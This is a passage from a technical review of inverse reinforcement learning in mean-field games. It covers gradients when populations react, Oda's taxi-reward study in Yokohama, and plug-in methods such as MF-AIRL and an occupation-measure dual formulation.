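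It multiplies the effect of a shift in the population on the log-likelihood by the size of the shift. Everything expensive is in dμ/dθ.

With plenty of data, M and R are both zero at the true θ. M is zero because the learner's crowd is then the same as the expert's. R is zero because probabilities sum to one whatever μ is, so the derivatives of their logarithms average to zero. The true θ therefore remains a stopping point of the update when both terms are left out. But omitting them can change the route there, add other stopping points, or make the update move away from the true θ.

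Oda derived a gradient of this kind for taxis, starting from the path-based form of the likelihood. If ρ is the probability of a pick-up on a road, the formula adds to the usual feature difference, for each road,

(expert's traffic) × (ρ^E − ρ^θ)/(1 − ρ^θ) × d log ρ^θ/dθ.

This extra term is zero on any road where the learner's pick-up probability already equals the expert's. Elsewhere, computing it requires the derivative of ρ^θ, which depends on how the whole fleet redistributes. Oda calls this derivative "not tractable".

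In the driver example with only choices as data, the omission does little harm. Let x̂ be the recorded share of drivers who chose A. The gradient per driver is

dL/dθ = (x̂ − x)/(x(1 − x)) · dx/dθ,

and holding the crowd fixed replaces dx/dθ with the larger direct effect. Both versions are zero when x = x̂, and both have the same sign elsewhere. Near θ = 2 the simpler one takes steps about 35 per cent too long, which a smaller step size corrects.

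The estimate of uncertainty is affected more. With 1,000 recorded choices, the standard error of θ is about 0.130, but a researcher who used the fixed-crowd sensitivity would report 0.096. Crowding damps the drivers' response to the fare, so their choices provide less information about θ than the fixed-crowd calculation implies. With several reward parameters, the inverse is a matrix and can change the direction of the update as well as its length.

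### What the full gradient costs

In a game with 1,000 states and 50 time steps, the population distribution is a list of 50,000 numbers. The matrix ∂Γ/∂μ describes how each of these responds to each of the others, so it has 50,000² = 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry. We can't assume that most entries are zero, because a crowd at one time step can affect the distribution at both earlier and later steps. For example, agents who expect a crowd at step 40 may change course at step 10.

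Computing the matrix column by column takes 50,000 pairs of backward and forward passes, and solving the linear system by ordinary elimination takes roughly 8 × 10¹³ more operations. Because the matrix depends on the current equilibrium, the researcher has to repeat both steps after every update of θ. The feature difference needs only one pair of passes once the equilibrium is known.

A large computer can handle this for 1,000 states, but the size of the matrix grows with the square of both the number of states and the number of steps. Oda's road network for Yokohama has 10,765 segments. Tracking a distribution over all of them for 50 steps would require a matrix with about 290 billion entries, or 2.3 terabytes. Oda avoids the time dimension by treating traffic in each half-hour as a steady state, which would reduce the matrix to 116 million entries.

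One could also differentiate through every iteration of the equilibrium solver. Thöni and colleagues reject this because the solver would have to store all its intermediate steps and the gradients can become unstable. They instead solve a single adjoint system, which gives the gradient without forming the large matrix.

Even with more computing power, the researcher can't compute the derivative ∂Γ/∂μ without knowing how the transition probabilities depend on the population. Chen and colleagues point out that the transition law is generally unknown in practice. Demonstrations from one equilibrium show this law at only one population distribution. Ten thousand shifts recorded while 63 per cent of drivers were in A give a good estimate of the chance of a passenger at x = 0.63, but they don't show what that chance would be at x = 0.70. A simulator that accepts any μ can supply the missing information,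 and so can natural variation. Oda, for example, uses daily changes in the number of empty taxis on each road to estimate how pick-ups depend on traffic. Otherwise the researcher has to assume a functional form, as Thöni and colleagues do when they take the structure of the game as known and fit only its parameters.

### When the derivative does not exist

The drivers' reaction reduces the direct effect because they avoid crowds. When crowds attract, the reaction amplifies it. In the example with two otherwise identical zones, the equilibrium condition with an extra advantage b for zone A is x = σ( k(x − ½) + b ), and differentiating gives

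dx/db = x(1 − x) · 1/(1 − k x(1 − x)).

At b = 0 and x = ½, the factor on the right is 1 when k = 0, 2 when k = 2, 4 when k = 3, and 40 when k = 3.9. It is infinite at k = 4. A step size suited to a market without crowd effects would be forty times too large at k = 3.9. Numerical errors in the computed equilibrium grow in the same way, because the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

For k = 6, the denominator reaches zero at x ≈ 0.21, where the low equilibrium disappears as b rises. In a larger game, the matrix I − ∂Γ/∂μ stops being invertible at the corresponding point.

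The formula can also give an answer that is useless for prediction. At k = 6 and b = 0, the even split is an equilibrium, and the factor there is 1/(1 − 1.5) = −2, which implies that making A more attractive reduces the share of drivers in A. That equilibrium does move down as b rises, but it is unstable, so a real population would leave it and gather in A. Summing the series of reactions, 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + …, would reveal the problem because the total grows without limit, but a program that simply inverts the matrix returns −2.

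At the outer equilibria, x ≈ 0.07 and x ≈ 0.93, the factor is about 1.65, so the share in A rises with b, as expected. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) studies games in which agents reinforce one another's choices, and uses the smallest and largest equilibria to characterise the direction in which equilibria move when a parameter changes. In its computer security example, a change in the effectiveness of a protective technology can shift the whole population towards higher security levels. Such results help a planner predict the sign of a change but do not give its size, which a gradient method needs.

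### Why feature matching loses its guarantees

In a fixed environment, a learner that matches the expert's features is guaranteed to earn the same reward as the expert. Anahtarci and colleagues show a stronger result for a mean-field game if the population stays fixed at the expert's distribution. If a policy reproduces that distribution and matches the expert's features, it earns the same reward as the expert in the same population. Since the expert's policy was a best response to that population, the new policy is too, and it forms an equilibrium with the observed distribution.

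The argument fails when the learner's crowd differs from the expert's. Their total rewards then come from two different environments, so the learner's policy need not be a best response in either, even if the totals are equal.

A small change to the driver example shows how this can happen. The chance of a passenger in A is now 1 − 0.8x, so crowding has a stronger effect, and zone B is unchanged. The only feature is a pick-up in A, and its weight θ is the fare. The average number of pick-ups in A across all drivers is x(1 − 0.8x). This is 0.30 both at x = 0.50, where each driver in A has a 60 per cent chance of a passenger, and at x = 0.75, where each has a 40 per cent chance.

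Suppose the true fare is 4.93, which puts 75 per cent of drivers in A. The equilibria for several candidate fares are:

| Candidate fare θ | Share in A | Pick-ups in A per driver | Expert's total minus learner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2.65 | 0.625 | 0.3125 | −0.0125 |
| 4.00 | 0.707 | 0.307 | −0.007 |
| 4.93 | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 6.00 | 0.789 | 0.291 | +0.009 |

Pick-ups peak at x = 0.625. Beyond that point, a higher fare draws in more drivers but lowers total pick-ups, because each new driver makes fewer pick-ups than the others lose. This can't happen in a fixed environment, where V₀ is convex and raising a feature's weight therefore never lowers the learner's total for that feature.

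The ordinary update raises θ when the expert's total is higher than the learner's and lowers it when the expert's is lower. At a candidate fare of 4.00 it therefore lowers the fare, although the true fare is higher. With small steps, it stops at 1.25, where half the drivers are in A instead of three quarters. Starting from 6.00, it keeps raising the fare without end, because pick-ups fall towards 0.20 as A fills up. The update reaches the true fare only if it starts at that fare.

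In a fixed environment, the log-likelihood is concave and the starting point doesn't matter. The learner in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, can take one gradient step after each small batch of demonstrations. With a moving crowd, two researchers who use the same data and the same update but start from different points can end up with different rewards, and one of them may exactly match the expert's totals at the wrong fare.

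The recorded choices readily distinguish a share of 0.75 from one of 0.50, so the problem is not in the demonstrations. The feature difference loses this information because it compares the expert's pick-ups in the expert's crowd with the learner's pick-ups in the learner's crowd. At θ = 4.00, the feature difference is −0.0071. Adding the mismatch term M, which is +0.0256, gives a fixed-crowd derivative of +0.0185, which has the right sign. Including the drivers' reaction reduces the derivative for choice data to about 0.0105.

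### The available methods

One option, which Oda uses, is to recompute the equilibrium after every update but drop the reaction term and keep the feature difference. Another is to hold the population at its observed distribution, which makes the environment fixed again. Chen and colleagues and Anahtarci and colleagues take this approach, which also makes the problem in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* convex when the reward is linear. The remaining option is to compute the full gradient. Thöni and colleagues make this tractable with the adjoint method, provided that the researcher can specify how the environment responds to the population.

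## Recomputing the equilibrium but keeping the ordinary gradient

Oda's method infers a reward for vacant taxis. It solves for the whole fleet's equilibrium at every candidate θ, so the pick-up chances match the traffic implied by that θ, but the update ignores how those chances change with θ. This keeps the computation manageable for a city's road network. Whether the method converges depends on the features and on how drivers react to one another.

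### How traffic determines the chance of a pick-up

In this model, a driver's state is a road segment, and an action is the choice of the next road. When a passenger gets in, the taxi goes to a destination drawn from the recorded trips, and the driver makes no choices until the drop-off. A driver who finds no passenger continues to the next road.

People waiting on a road form a queue. They arrive at rate λ and give up at rate σ, while vacant taxis pass at rate μ, which here is a flow of taxis rather than a share of the population. Oda assumes that the number of people waiting has a Poisson distribution with mean λ/(μ + σ). The probability that a passing taxi finds at least one of them is then

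ρ(μ) = 1 − exp( −λ/(μ + σ) ).

Suppose λ = 2 and σ = 5 per half-hour. If 15 vacant taxis pass in that time, each has a 9.5 per cent chance of picking up a passenger, and together they make 1.43 pick-ups on average. If 30 pass, each taxi's chance falls to 5.6 per cent and the total rises to 1.67, so doubling the number of taxis increases pick-ups by only 17 per cent.

The flow μ depends in turn on the drivers' policy. A vacant taxi on road s has either just dropped off a passenger there or come from a neighbouring road s′ without finding one:

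μₛ = μ⁰ₛ + Σₛ′ (1 − ρ(μₛ′)) · π(s | s′) · μₛ′.

The drop-off rate μ⁰ also depends on traffic. The fleet has a fixed number of taxis, so when fewer are vacant, more are carrying passengers and will soon drop them off.

The model treats each half-hour as a separate equilibrium, assuming that demand changes little over the period drivers plan for. Drivers respond to the average conditions they know from experience, because they can't see where the other taxis are. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes Buchholz's similar economic model of New York taxis, in which the numbers of riders and vacant cabs in an area determine how many riders find a cab, and each driver is too small to affect the market.

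### The equilibrium loop and the reward update

For a given θ, Oda's algorithm starts from a guess of the traffic μ and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the pick-up probabilities and drop-off rates from μ.
2. Find the soft best response by value iteration, the repeated soft Bellman update.
3. Propagate the policy: start taxis at the drop-off points, move them through the network according to the policy, and count how many pass along each road.
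4. Replace μ with a weighted average, (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the new count.

The loop ends when μ changes by less than a chosen tolerance. In the second step, the value of turning into a road is

Q(s, a) = g(s, a) + ρ · E[ γʰ V(destination) ] + (1 − ρ) · γ^τ V(next road),

where g is the reward, h is the length of the passenger's trip and τ is the time needed to drive along the road.

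The averaging in the fourth step keeps drivers from all rushing to the same place and then all leaving it. In the earlier two-zone example with an entropy weight of 0.1, plain repetition never settled. With α = 0.3, the share in zone A rises from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.86, and settles at the equilibrium of 0.872. Averaging is unnecessary when each round is a contraction. Akbaş and colleagues use plain repetition to compute the equilibrium of a network in which users choose between an expensive, reliable route and a cheap one that gets worse as more users have bad connections.

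Once the traffic has settled, the algorithm compares it with the recorded traffic μ^E and updates the reward:

Δ = Σ (μ^E − μ^θ) · f

θ ← θ · exp( −η Δ/√|Δ| ).

The sum runs over all permitted moves from one road to the next, and f lists the features of each move. The fitted reward is −θ·f, so θ measures costs. If the recorded drivers use main roads more than the learner does, the cost of main roads falls. Multiplying by an exponential keeps positive costs positive.

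The features include travel time, road class, the type of turn and how often taxis used the road in an earlier period. Each move also has its own indicator, so the reward for every turn can vary independently. Training consists of 100 updates. The learning rate η starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 per cent with each update.

### What the update leaves out

To justify dropping the term with d log ρ^θ/dθ from the exact gradient, Oda assumes that ρ is much smaller than 1, which makes ρ approximately λ/(μ + σ). Substituting this into the term gives, for each road,

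−(μ^E − μ^θ) · ρ^E · μ^E/(μ^θ + σ − λ) · d log ρ^θ/dθ.

The published version has a plus sign in front of this term, but the algebra gives a minus. The error does not affect the algorithm, which keeps only the feature difference. Oda drops the term as negligible because it contains the factor ρ^E.

For the road with 15 taxis per half-hour, the factor ρ^E · μ^E/(μ^θ + σ − λ) is about 0.08 when the learner's traffic is close to the recorded traffic. The approximation is good if the derivative of log ρ is moderate, but a low chance of a pick-up can also make that derivative large. A driver with a 5 per cent chance on each road passes about twenty roads before finding a passenger, so if one route has a costly feature on every road and another has it on none, a change in that feature's weight can count twenty times in the choice between them. Also, the ordinary gradient for the cost of a single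 turn depends only on traffic making that turn, whereas the dropped term sums small contributions from every road to which the traffic moves.

The reward initially included the expected fare, ρ times the average fare from that road, but the derivative of this term also depends on how the fleet redistributes. As a further simplification, Oda removes the fare from the reward and reports that learning became more stable and robust as a result. Drivers in the fitted model can still benefit from finding passengers, because they incur no search costs while carrying one.

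The mismatch term M is also absent, because the derivation starts from the path-based likelihood, whose gradient doesn't contain it separately. But the algorithm computes the causal policy, for which M does matter away from the solution. The pick-up model gives the transition probabilities under both the recorded and the learner's traffic, so computing M would take only one more forward pass, started from the difference between them.

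### When the update converges

Let F(θ) be the learner's feature totals in the equilibrium for θ, and F^E the expert's. With θ as reward weights, the simplest version of the update is

θ ← θ + η ( F^E − F(θ) ).

Near a θ at which the totals match, each update multiplies the remaining error by approximately I − ηJ, where

J = dF/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂μ) · dμ/dθ.

J is the total derivative of the learner's feature totals with respect to θ. It includes the shift in the equilibrium because the algorithm solves for a new equilibrium after each change in θ, even though the update never computes that shift. If every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, small enough steps converge from any nearby starting point. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, some errors grow however small the steps are.

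Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, use the same condition to explain why pairs of neural networks trained against each other often fail to settle. In the notation used here, their limit on the step size is

η < 2 Re(z)/|z|² for every eigenvalue z of J.

In a fixed environment, J is the matrix of second derivatives of the convex function V₀, so its eigenvalues are real and never negative. A reacting population can make J asymmetric and its eigenvalues complex, and θ then spirals around the solution. With an eigenvalue of 0.1, the updates converge for any step size below 20, but with a pair of eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, they converge only for step sizes below 0.198. Even at the best step size, halving the error then takes about 140 updates.

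With a single reward parameter, the condition is that raising θ must raise the learner's feature total. It fails in the earlier crowding example, where a higher fare reduces the number of pick-ups in zone A. Suppose that the observer of that market instead knows the fare, 4.93, and wants to infer how much drivers like zone A for other reasons. The feature is now the choice of A itself, and its total is the share x of drivers who go there. At x = 0.75,

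J = 1/(1/C + K) ≈ 0.102,

where C = x(1 − x) = 0.1875 is the response of x with the crowd held fixed, and K = 4.44 is the rate at which A's advantage falls as it fills. J is positive, so any step below about 19.6 converges.

The formula extends to many zones, with C and K as matrices. Every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part if each agent chooses once, the features count only choices, no feature is redundant, and crowds repel agents. If each zone's payoff also depends only on its own crowd, the feature difference is the exact gradient of a concave function. That function isn't the likelihood, but small steps still converge from any starting point if some finite θ matches the expert's totals.

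Oda's features also count choices once the fare is removed from the reward, which may explain why removing it helped. Oda also uses a separate indicator for each move, so when all the feature totals match, the traffic on every road matches too, and therefore so do the pick-up probabilities and the policy. This prevents the learner from stopping at a wrong crowd with the right totals, as it did in the crowding example, although the match is only approximate because Oda adds a penalty to prevent overfitting.

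But a taxi driver makes many choices in a row, and other drivers affect the transition probabilities, so the result for a single choice may not apply. Oda doesn't prove that J satisfies the condition. Dividing by √|Δ| also makes steps relatively large near the solution, because when the mismatch falls by a factor of 100, the step falls only by a factor of 10. With a constant learning rate, θ would keep overshooting. The learning rate instead shrinks to about 13 per cent of its initial value, which limits the overshooting.

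### Results from Yokohama

The data are GPS records of vacant taxis in Yokohama, Monday to Thursday between 7:00 and 22:00. Oda learned the reward from twelve weeks in summer 2019, with separate weights for each of five three-hour periods. The tests used eight weeks from December 2019 and four weeks from April 2020, when COVID-19 had sharply reduced demand. For each test period, the algorithm kept the learned reward and computed a new equilibrium under the new conditions.

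The error is the difference between predicted and recorded traffic on each road, weighted by the road's length, summed over all roads and divided by the total recorded distance. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and it can exceed 1. In a further test, Oda removed all demand from one district, Nishi-ku.

| Method | Dec 2019 | Apr 2020 | Dec 2019, no demand in Nishi-ku | Apr 2020, no demand in Nishi-ku |
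|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time as the only cost, best response to the old traffic | 2.867 | 2.381 | 2.780 | 2.321 |
| Travel time as the only cost, new equilibrium | 0.943 | 1.076 | 0.923 | 1.078 |
| Turn frequencies copied from summer 2019 | 0.230 | 0.349 | 0.726 | 0.813 |
| Learned reward, new equilibrium | 0.223 | 0.328 | 0.291 | 0.391 |

With travel time as the only cost, recomputing the equilibrium reduces the error by 67 per cent in December and 55 per cent in April. The benefit of learning a reward instead of copying old behaviour is less clear, because the learned reward's error is only 3 and 6 per cent lower in the two ordinary tests.

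The learned reward clearly outperforms copying only when the district loses its demand, with errors 60 and 52 per cent lower. However, Oda created the traffic used as the correct answer in this test by deleting the trips in Nishi-ku from the records, so it doesn't show where drivers would have gone if passengers there had disappeared.

The learned reward was also less sensitive to missing data than copying was. When the training data lacked 10 per cent of the roads, its error in December was 0.411, compared with 0.542 for copying. Computing an equilibrium policy took a few seconds on a single processor, and the time doesn't depend on the number of taxis. At five seconds per equilibrium, 100 reward updates for one half-hour period would take about eight minutes.

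The experiments don't compare the update with the full gradient, so they can't show how much the dropped term matters. They also don't include a reward learned with the traffic held at its recorded level.

Oda then used the fitted model to choose the number of taxis for each half-hour, weighing fares against driving costs. In the simulation, the chosen number was lower than the actual number from the end of the morning peak until about 16:00. This result assumes that drivers' costs stay the same when the fleet changes size. That assumption may not hold, because one feature in the model is how often taxis used each road in the past, which partly reflects the old fleet's traffic.

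### Congested roads and different drivers

In Oda's model, taxis compete for passengers but don't slow one another down, and all drivers have the same reward. The paper names traffic jams and differences between drivers as possible extensions.

Research on route choice also models congestion. In *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022), travel times depend on traffic, and travellers choose routes with logit probabilities, which gives a soft equilibrium. *WardropNet* (2024) uses a neural network to learn how travel costs depend on traffic, then computes the resulting equilibrium in another layer. It is trained on observed flows to predict flows in new conditions, not to recover what drivers want.

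Anahtarci and colleagues recover rewards in a routing game where the preferred route changes with the driver's state. They compare a linear reward with one built from kernels, functions that measure how similar two situations are. With a comparable number of parameters, the kernel reward reduced the error in the recovered policy by more than a factor of ten. Their method holds the population at its observed distribution, so it doesn't need to recompute the equilibrium during fitting.

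When agents have different rewards, *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* infers a hidden variable from the demonstrations and lets the reward depend on it. This avoids adding explicit agent types to the game, which would raise new questions about whether an equilibrium exists and is unique. Drivers may also react to a particular vehicle instead of to overall traffic. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) estimates payoffs from simulated traffic encounters of this kind, in which two players each have two actions.

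Predictions after a change in prices or roads remain largely untested. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed research on route and activity choice up to August 2026 and found little evidence on how travellers respond to actual interventions or on feedback from congestion. One study of Shanghai taxis predicted routes to destinations excluded from training, but this does not show that the reward would stay the same under a new policy. A flexible reward can also absorb the effects of congestion, which then look like preferences.

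Tran and colleagues recommend fitting the model to data from before a toll or road closure, recomputing the equilibrium under the new conditions without refitting, and comparing the prediction with what travellers do. Oda's test on April 2020 comes close to this, since the reward was learned from the previous summer's data. But the large change was in demand, and copying the old turn frequencies did almost as well as the model.

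## Holding the population at its observed distribution

If the recorded agents were in equilibrium, a researcher can estimate the population distribution μ from the demonstrations as the share of recorded agents in each state. The plug-in method inserts this estimate into the rewards and transition probabilities and holds it fixed while θ changes, so each candidate reward defines an ordinary single-agent problem. The reaction term disappears because μ no longer depends on θ, and for a linear reward the gradient is again the difference in feature totals.

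### The drivers with a fixed crowd

Suppose an observer of the two-zone market sees 63.4 per cent of drivers in zone A and wants to infer the fare θ there. With that crowd, a driver finds a passenger with probability 0.683 in A and 0.817 in B. The log-odds of choosing A are log(0.634/0.366) = 0.549, and for a soft best response they equal the difference in expected fares:

0.683 · θ − 0.817 = 0.549.

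The solution is θ = 2.00, the true fare. An observer who assumed that every driver finds a passenger would instead solve θ − 1 = 0.549 and get 1.55, mistaking the drivers' reluctance to join a crowd for a low fare.

The policy matches the observed crowd only at θ = 2.00. At θ = 1, the soft best response to the observed crowd sends 46.7 per cent of drivers to A, although the model assumes that 63.4 per cent are there. The real equilibrium for θ = 1 is an even split. The model's intermediate predictions are therefore wrong, although its final prediction is correct.

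Holding the crowd fixed also makes feature matching work in the example where it failed. In that example, the chance of a passenger in A was 1 − 0.8x and the true fare was 4.93. An update that recomputed the equilibrium moved the fare further from 4.93, whether it started too high or too low. With x held at its observed value of 0.75, the chance in A stays at 0.40, so a higher fare always raises the learner's pick-ups. At a candidate fare of 4.00, the learner makes 0.269 pick-ups per driver against the expert's 0.300, and the update raises the fare. At 6.00, the learner makes 0.329, and the update lowers the fare. With small steps, the updates reach 4.93 from any starting fare.

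Multiple equilibria cause no difficulty either, because the method does not need to compute an equilibrium. In the market where crowds attract and k = 6, the population may settle at 0.07 or at 0.93. The plug-in estimate of zone A's extra advantage is about zero in both cases, which is correct.

Sampling error in the observed crowd carries over to the estimate. The inferred fare is 1.97 if 63 of 100 recorded drivers chose A, 1.64 if 59 did, and 2.41 if 68 did. With 100 choices, the standard error of the inferred fare is about 0.41.

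With only choices as data, the plug-in estimate here equals the maximum-likelihood estimate that recomputes the equilibrium, because both are the fare at which the observed share is an equilibrium. The plug-in method does not use the information about θ in the search outcomes. Using it would reduce the standard error to about 0.36, but only if the researcher knows how the chance of finding a passenger changes with the crowd. The plug-in method needs that chance only at the observed crowd, where it can be estimated directly from the recorded searches.

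### Replacing the likelihood

Chen and colleagues build their method, mean-field adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MF-AIRL), on this substitution. From M recorded trajectories they estimate

μ̂ₜ(s) = (number of trajectories in state s at time t) / M.

They start from the path-based likelihood. To justify that form, they compare two distributions over trajectories by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Given the equilibrium population, the soft best response is the policy whose trajectories come closest to a distribution in which probability grows exponentially with total reward. Replacing μ^θ with μ̂ then gives

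L̂(θ) = (average of R̂(τ) over the demonstrations) − log Ẑ(θ), with R̂(τ) = Σₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ, μ̂ₜ).

The logarithms of the transition probabilities no longer contain θ and drop out. The remaining expression has the same form as the single-agent objective.

Chen and colleagues call this model "misspecified" because it treats the policy and the population as independent, when in equilibrium each determines the other. They also prove that it is consistent, meaning that as M grows, μ̂ converges to the expert's true distribution and, with probability one, the equation ∇L̂ = 0 has a root that maximises the original likelihood. For the drivers, this root is the fare at which policy and crowd agree. The theorem does not guarantee that a search will find this root or that no other reward satisfies the equation.

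The printed definition of Ẑ needs correcting because it sums exp(R̂) over only the demonstrated trajectories. L̂ is then largest when all demonstrated trajectories have the same total reward, so a reward of zero everywhere would maximise it. For the argument to work, the sum has to include the feasible trajectories that the expert did not take, weighted by their transition probabilities.

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) further object, in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, that when transitions are random, the exponent of the path-based form should contain the soft Q values instead of the immediate rewards. (The exact form also subtracts V in each state.) The theorem therefore concerns the maximiser of an approximate likelihood, although the algorithm built on the theorem is sounder than that likelihood.

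### The discriminator and the sampler

Even with a fixed population, Ẑ is a sum over too many trajectories to list. Importance sampling estimates it by drawing trajectories from some policy and weighting each one to correct for how likely that policy was to produce it. The estimate is least noisy when the policy favours the trajectories that contribute most to the sum. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced for single agents in 2018, trains such a policy and the reward together.

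The method uses a discriminator, a classifier that tries to distinguish the expert's actions from the sampler's. Its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ),

where π is the sampler's policy and f is the candidate reward, evaluated at μ̂. (The published formula has a misprint in the denominator, but the sampler's update below follows only from this version.) MF-AIRL alternates between two updates:

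- Discriminator: change f to increase E_expert[ Σₜ log D ] + E_sampler[ Σₜ log(1 − D) ].
- Sampler: change π to increase E_sampler[ Σₜ ( log D − log(1 − D) ) ], which equals E_sampler[ Σₜ ( f − log π ) ].

The sampler maximizes expected reward plus entropy, so it moves towards the soft best response to μ̂ under the current f. Because the population changes over time, the method trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last.

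Suppose the sampler in the driver example starts by choosing A half the time. The best discriminator gives a probability of 0.634/(0.634 + 0.5) = 0.559 that a choice of A came from the expert, and 0.423 that a choice of B did. The corresponding values of f are log 0.634 = −0.456 for A and log 0.366 = −1.005 for B. Their difference, 0.549, is the expert's log-odds of choosing A. Together with the known chances of a passenger, it gives θ = 2.00. After training on this f, the sampler chooses A 63.4 per cent of the time, and the discriminator can do no better than guess.

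When the sampler reproduces the expert's policy, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which requires f = log π^E. This is the reward with v = 0 in Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's formula for the rewards that produce π^E in a fixed environment. The formula also holds for random transitions, so the expert's policy is a correct stopping point even where the path-based likelihood is wrong. To separate the underlying reward from shaping, MF-AIRL defines f as the sum of a reward and a shaping term that may depend on the population.

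### Five simulated games

Chen and colleagues tested MF-AIRL on five games, using trajectories of 50 time steps:

- Investment: firms with a product quality from 0 to 9 decide whether to pay to improve it, and improvements are about half as large when the average quality is high.
- Malware: a computer's infection level rises at random until its owner pays to reset it to zero.
- Virus: a version of the epidemic model described earlier.
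- Rock-paper-scissors: an agent's reward depends on the shares of the population playing each move.
- Left-right: agents choose a side and lose reward in proportion to the crowd there.

The population affects the transition probabilities only in the investment and virus games. In the other three it affects only the rewards, so these games don't test the part of the plug-in method that fixes the transition probabilities.

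The two comparison methods were the reduction to a single population-level decision process and mean field IRL (MFIRL), an individual-level method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022. MFIRL also uses the observed population, but it assumes a hard equilibrium and searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour earns more than the alternatives. All three methods used the same neural network for the reward, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

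When demonstrations came from a soft equilibrium at β = 1, MF-AIRL came closest to the expert in every game, given the same number of demonstrations. MFIRL still deviated from the expert when it had many demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to explain suboptimal actions. The population-level reduction deviated the most.

They then changed the transition probabilities, trained each method on 100 demonstrations from the original game, and tested the learned reward in the new one. In a separate test, they kept the game fixed but took demonstrations from equilibria with little or no entropy. The table gives the policy deviation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the learned one, summed over all states and time steps (lower is better).

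| Game | New transitions: MF-AIRL | New transitions: MFIRL | β = 0: MF-AIRL | β = 0: MFIRL | β = 0.1: MF-AIRL | β = 0.1: MFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Malware | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Virus | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 6.11 | 6.56 | 9.71 | 9.36 | 7.09 | 8.40 |
| Left-right | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

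Under new transitions, MF-AIRL's policy was closer to the expert's than MFIRL's was in all five games, but MFIRL's return, measured with the true reward, was closer to the expert's in the investment and malware games. In the investment game, the expert earned −35.87, MFIRL −35.92 and MF-AIRL −35.19. A learned policy can earn more than a soft expert because the expert gives up some reward to act more randomly.

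This transfer test is easier than it looks because Chen and colleagues computed the new equilibrium from the true reward, then scored the learned reward by its soft best response to that population. The test did not require using the learned reward to predict how the population would move, which is the prediction a planner needs.

With no entropy in the demonstrations, MFIRL averaged better than MF-AIRL on both policy deviation and return in all five games. The difference in policy deviation was only 0.01 in investment and malware, but in the left-right game the expert's return was −0.52, compared with −1.70 for MFIRL and −2.60 for MF-AIRL. MFIRL's returns varied more between runs because, according to Chen and colleagues, a hard best response need not be unique. At β = 0.1, MF-AIRL was closer to the expert in every game on both measures. A method's assumption about how experts choose therefore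 matters most when their choices are nearly deterministic.

### The observed population as a constraint

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi fix the population in a different way. They study games without an end, in which the population distribution has settled to a constant μ^E, and they assume that the expert is in a hard equilibrium. Many policies may match the expert's feature totals. They choose the one that solves

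maximise the causal entropy H(π)

subject to:

- Feature matching: π has the same expected discounted feature totals as the expert when the population is μ^E.
- Invariance: μ^E(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μ^E(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, μ^E) for every state s′.

Any policy that satisfies both conditions forms a hard equilibrium with μ^E under the true reward, even if it differs from the expert's policy. This conclusion requires the true reward to be a linear combination of the chosen features.

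As a problem about policies, this is not convex, because the feature total at a later step contains products of action probabilities from earlier steps. Anahtarci and colleagues therefore switch to the occupation measure ν(s, a). If the agent starts in μ^E and the policy keeps that distribution invariant, the agent is distributed as μ^E at every step. The policy is then simply

π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / μ^E(s),

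and the problem becomes

maximise (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ν(s, a) · [ −log( ν(s, a)/μ^E(s) ) ]

subject to:

- (1/(1 − γ)) Σ φ(s, a, μ^E) ν(s, a) = expert's feature totals
- Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ^E) ν(s, a) = μ^E(s′) for every s′
- Σₐ ν(s, a) = μ^E(s) for every s
- ν(s, a) ≥ 0.

Every constraint is linear in ν, and the objective is concave. The linearity depends on holding the population fixed at μ^E. If the population were an unknown μ, the invariance constraint would multiply ν by transition probabilities that depend on μ.

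### The dual problem and its gradient

To solve the problem, Anahtarci and colleagues attach a multiplier to each equality constraint: θ to the features, ξ(s′) to the invariance of each state, and λ(s) to its total. For given multipliers, the best occupation measure is

ν(s, a) ∝ μ^E(s) · exp( θ·φ(s, a, μ^E) + (1 − γ)[ λ(s) + Σₛ′ ξ(s′)( P(s′ | s, a, μ^E) − μ^E(s′) ) ] ).

Let S be the sum of the right-hand side over all states and actions. The dual problem is to minimise

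g(θ, λ, ξ) = (1/(1 − γ)) log S − θ·(expert's feature totals) − Σₛ λ(s) μ^E(s).

This function is convex and has no constraints. Its gradient has three parts:

- ∇_θ g = learner's feature totals − expert's feature totals
- ∇_ξ g = Σ P(· | s, a, μ^E) ν(s, a) − μ^E
- ∇_λ g = Σₐ ν(·, a) − μ^E.

Each part measures how far the current ν is from satisfying one set of constraints.

Computing the gradient doesn't require a planning algorithm. Within a state, the probability of an action is proportional to exp( θ·φ + (1 − γ) Σₛ′ ξ(s′) P(s′ | s, a, μ^E) ), so ξ plays the same role as the next state's value in the soft Bellman equations. Gradient descent finds ξ along with θ, whereas the usual method solves a planning problem for every candidate reward. With 1,000 states and ten features, the search has 2,010 unknowns.

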